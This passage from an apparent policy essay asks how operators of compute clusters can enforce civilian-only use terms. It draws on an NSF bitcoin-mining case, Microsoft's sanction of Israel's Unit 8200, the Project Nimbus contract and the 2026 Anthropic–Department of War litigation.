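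Pausing jobs for each review would delay honest users. Four pauses of four working days each would take up a quarter of a three-month allocation, so the operator would have to let jobs continue during reviews. The operator would also stop some honest projects by mistake. If each review wrongly stopped 2% of them, four reviews would interrupt nearly 8%. For a grant as small as the consortium's, one review halfway through may be the most either side would tolerate.

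### Sanctions at public supercomputers

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes the clearest published case of forbidden work on public research machines, which involved bitcoin and dates from about 2013.

1. One weekend, staff at a supercomputing centre noticed an open connection from a user's account to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and checked whether someone had stolen the account.
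2. The user told them that the processes were part of his research. The centre later established that they were mining bitcoin, which means earning the currency by doing calculations for its network.
3. The centre alerted the other centres that NSF funded. One of them found that the same user had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state.
4. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his accounts, along with those of his whole research group.
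5. His university investigated and found that he had used its own machines to mine a second currency, Litecoin.

The user had produced about 78 bitcoins, at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. According to Fox News, he may have tried to hide his activity by reaching one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe. Investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute him, because he had a valid account. They recommended that NSF recover the costs and bar him from federal funding. NSF proposed barring him, then settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service.

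The centres could act quickly because ordinary research projects don't involve mining, and a mining program's purpose is clear from the program itself. The user claimed to be doing "research", which staff could disprove by finding out what the program did. The consortium could make the same claim about a model it was secretly building for a defence contractor, and the claim would be true but incomplete.

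Freezing the whole group's accounts may have been a sensible precaution while the centres worked out who was involved. It gives colleagues and supervisors a reason to watch each other, but it also halts the work of people who did nothing wrong.

None of these NSF cases concerns the purpose of an AI model. Such cases may have gone unreported, because an operator can close an account or turn down a renewal without announcing it. But unreported cases provide no precedent for how an operator would prove such a breach or how severely it would punish one.

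### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Lawfare identifies the unit as Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. Microsoft was enforcing its standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft learned of the problem from The Guardian. Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review began after the newspaper reported on 6 August that the Israeli military was using Azure, the company's cloud, to store phone calls from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

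Reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account, such as the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

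This is a better result for enforcement than the limits of telemetry might suggest. The reviewers knew what to look for because they had a specific allegation. Billing records alone would not have revealed that the files were intercepted phone calls, since a film archive might also need a great deal of storage. Similarly, a cluster operator that received the consortium's email to the defence contractor could check it against the dates, sizes and names of the jobs in its logs. Good records are therefore worth keeping even if an operator can't detect a breach unaided.

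Microsoft announced its sanction seven weeks after the article, too late to keep the data where it was. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount stored there at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

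Microsoft stopped its own services from supporting the programme, as its terms required. The unit lost the AI services and had to move a huge archive quickly, which was probably a real inconvenience, but it may have continued the surveillance much as before with another supplier.

### The Project Nimbus contract

Amazon may have had less freedom to act than Microsoft. Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. The Guardian reported from leaked documents that the two companies can't suspend or withdraw Israel's access, according to an excerpt from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This applies to security services and military units as well as civilian agencies.

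The magazine +972 worked on the same investigation. Its article, *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, which appears in Pearls and Irritations, reports that the contract bars the companies from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service or they change their policies. Israeli officials had worried that activists would sue the companies in Europe and press them to end the relationship. The Jerusalem Post also reported the terms, but it relied on The Guardian, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

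Google has described the arrangement differently. A spokesperson told The Intercept, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the ministries using Nimbus agree to Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. She added that the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that Google's general terms don't cover the deal. Both accounts could be partly right if the ministries accepted terms written specially for Nimbus.

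The evidence for the ban on suspension is fairly good because it comes from documents and fits The Intercept's earlier report, but seeing the full contract would settle the question. Google and Amazon have denied evading any legal obligations, but that denial does not cover whether they gave up the right to cut off a customer.

If the reports are accurate, Google or Amazon could have complete proof of a breach of their terms and still be unable to withdraw the service. A European gigafactory could make the same mistake by guaranteeing that it will never cut off an anchor customer. It needs that customer's early commitment to finance the site, so it may well agree if the customer asks for such a guarantee.

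### When the user can punish the supplier

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a supplier tries to keep a use restriction that a powerful customer rejects, although it concerns access to an AI model rather than to a cluster.

The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree at a meeting on 24 February 2026. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain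 risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work, or use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without limits.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth applied the label under two different laws. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to cancellations.

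#### The arguments

The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier that kept control over how the military used its product. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in the middle of operations.

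Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier. In court, it argued that the label was retaliation for its public criticism, and that the laws in question were meant for saboteurs and hostile states.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for the department was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and had no direct view of how the department used Claude. The government version scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic was therefore in roughly the same position as a cluster operator after the weights have left the cluster, because it depended on a promise that the customer no longer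 wanted to give.

#### The rulings

The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the label under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation, and pointed out that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. It also noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another vendor.

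On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The department could not be certain that the model would work when needed.

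Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that somebody may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read "manipulate" as operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as considering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at people who subvert a product through deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable.

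CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling for the same reason. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling stands until the full court agrees to hear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

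A public operator may not face the same legal threat, but it can be just as dependent on a user. If a government pays for the cluster, the operator can hardly cut off that government's defence ministry for breaking a rule the government no longer likes. The formula for deterrence then applies to the operator too, because it will enforce the rule only if doing so would harm it less than ignoring the breach.

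### How the breaches came to light, and where the use went

| Case | How it came to light | Who could act | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Staff noticed an odd network connection | Both centres, the university and NSF | The centres stopped it |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | A newspaper with inside sources | Microsoft, over its own services | The data reportedly moved within days |
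| Project Nimbus | Leaks revealed the terms, not a proven breach | Reportedly neither supplier could suspend access | The terms reportedly protect it |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The customer openly asked for the limits to go | Mainly the customer | The department began removing Claude |

Technical monitoring exposed the mining, which was a forbidden type of program. The decisive evidence of a forbidden purpose came from The Guardian's sources, who knew what Microsoft could not see. An operator that wants to enforce "civilian research only" should probably spend less on chip monitoring and more on making it easy and safe for people to report a breach. NERSC already requires its staff and users to report misuse. In the consortium's case, a junior researcher who had seen the email to the contractor would be a far better source than any hardware reading.

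To act on a breach, an operator needs leverage over the user as well as evidence. The centres in the mining case had both, because the user was a single researcher who needed them more than they needed him. They also shared what they knew, and he was excluded from other machines too. Microsoft could act only on its own cloud, and no agreement required its competitors to refuse the same work.

When other suppliers are willing, a sanction tends to move the use elsewhere rather than end it. Hegseth pointed out to Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. A sanction can still be useful to an operator, which is responsible for its own cluster. But a donor that wants less military AI in the world, and not just on its own machines, should expect much less from a ban.

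### Whether unenforced terms do any good

Defenders of use restrictions can reply that most users are honest. Suppose 100 projects apply to a cluster, ten of them would do some military work if the rules allowed it, and eight of those ten would drop the idea on reading a clear ban. The ban then prevents four-fifths of the military work without inspections. Universities add to the effect, because their lawyers read the terms and researchers don't want to answer to administrators for a breach. A written ban also gives an operator grounds to act later. Microsoft's terms let the company justify its decision once the newspaper had supplied the evidence.

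The opposing view is that such terms mainly shift blame from the operator to the user. The operator can advertise a civilian cluster, collect a signed declaration from each user and point to those declarations when something goes wrong. When asked about Nimbus, Google similarly cited terms of service that, according to documents The Intercept obtained, did not govern the contract. An unenforced rule can also reward dishonesty, since scrupulous users turn down military contracts that less scrupulous competitors then accept.

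Use restrictions both steer users and shift blame, and the balance depends largely on the wording. A specific rule, such as NLR's ban on designing weapons of mass destruction, steers users more and shifts blame less than a vague one like "civilian research only".

An operator can keep most of the benefit of its use restrictions by being open about what it checks. It could publish how many projects it reviewed each year, how many it refused or stopped, and which conditions rest entirely on the user's word. Honest users would still follow the rules, and donors and the public would know that a signed declaration does not mean the operator inspected the project.
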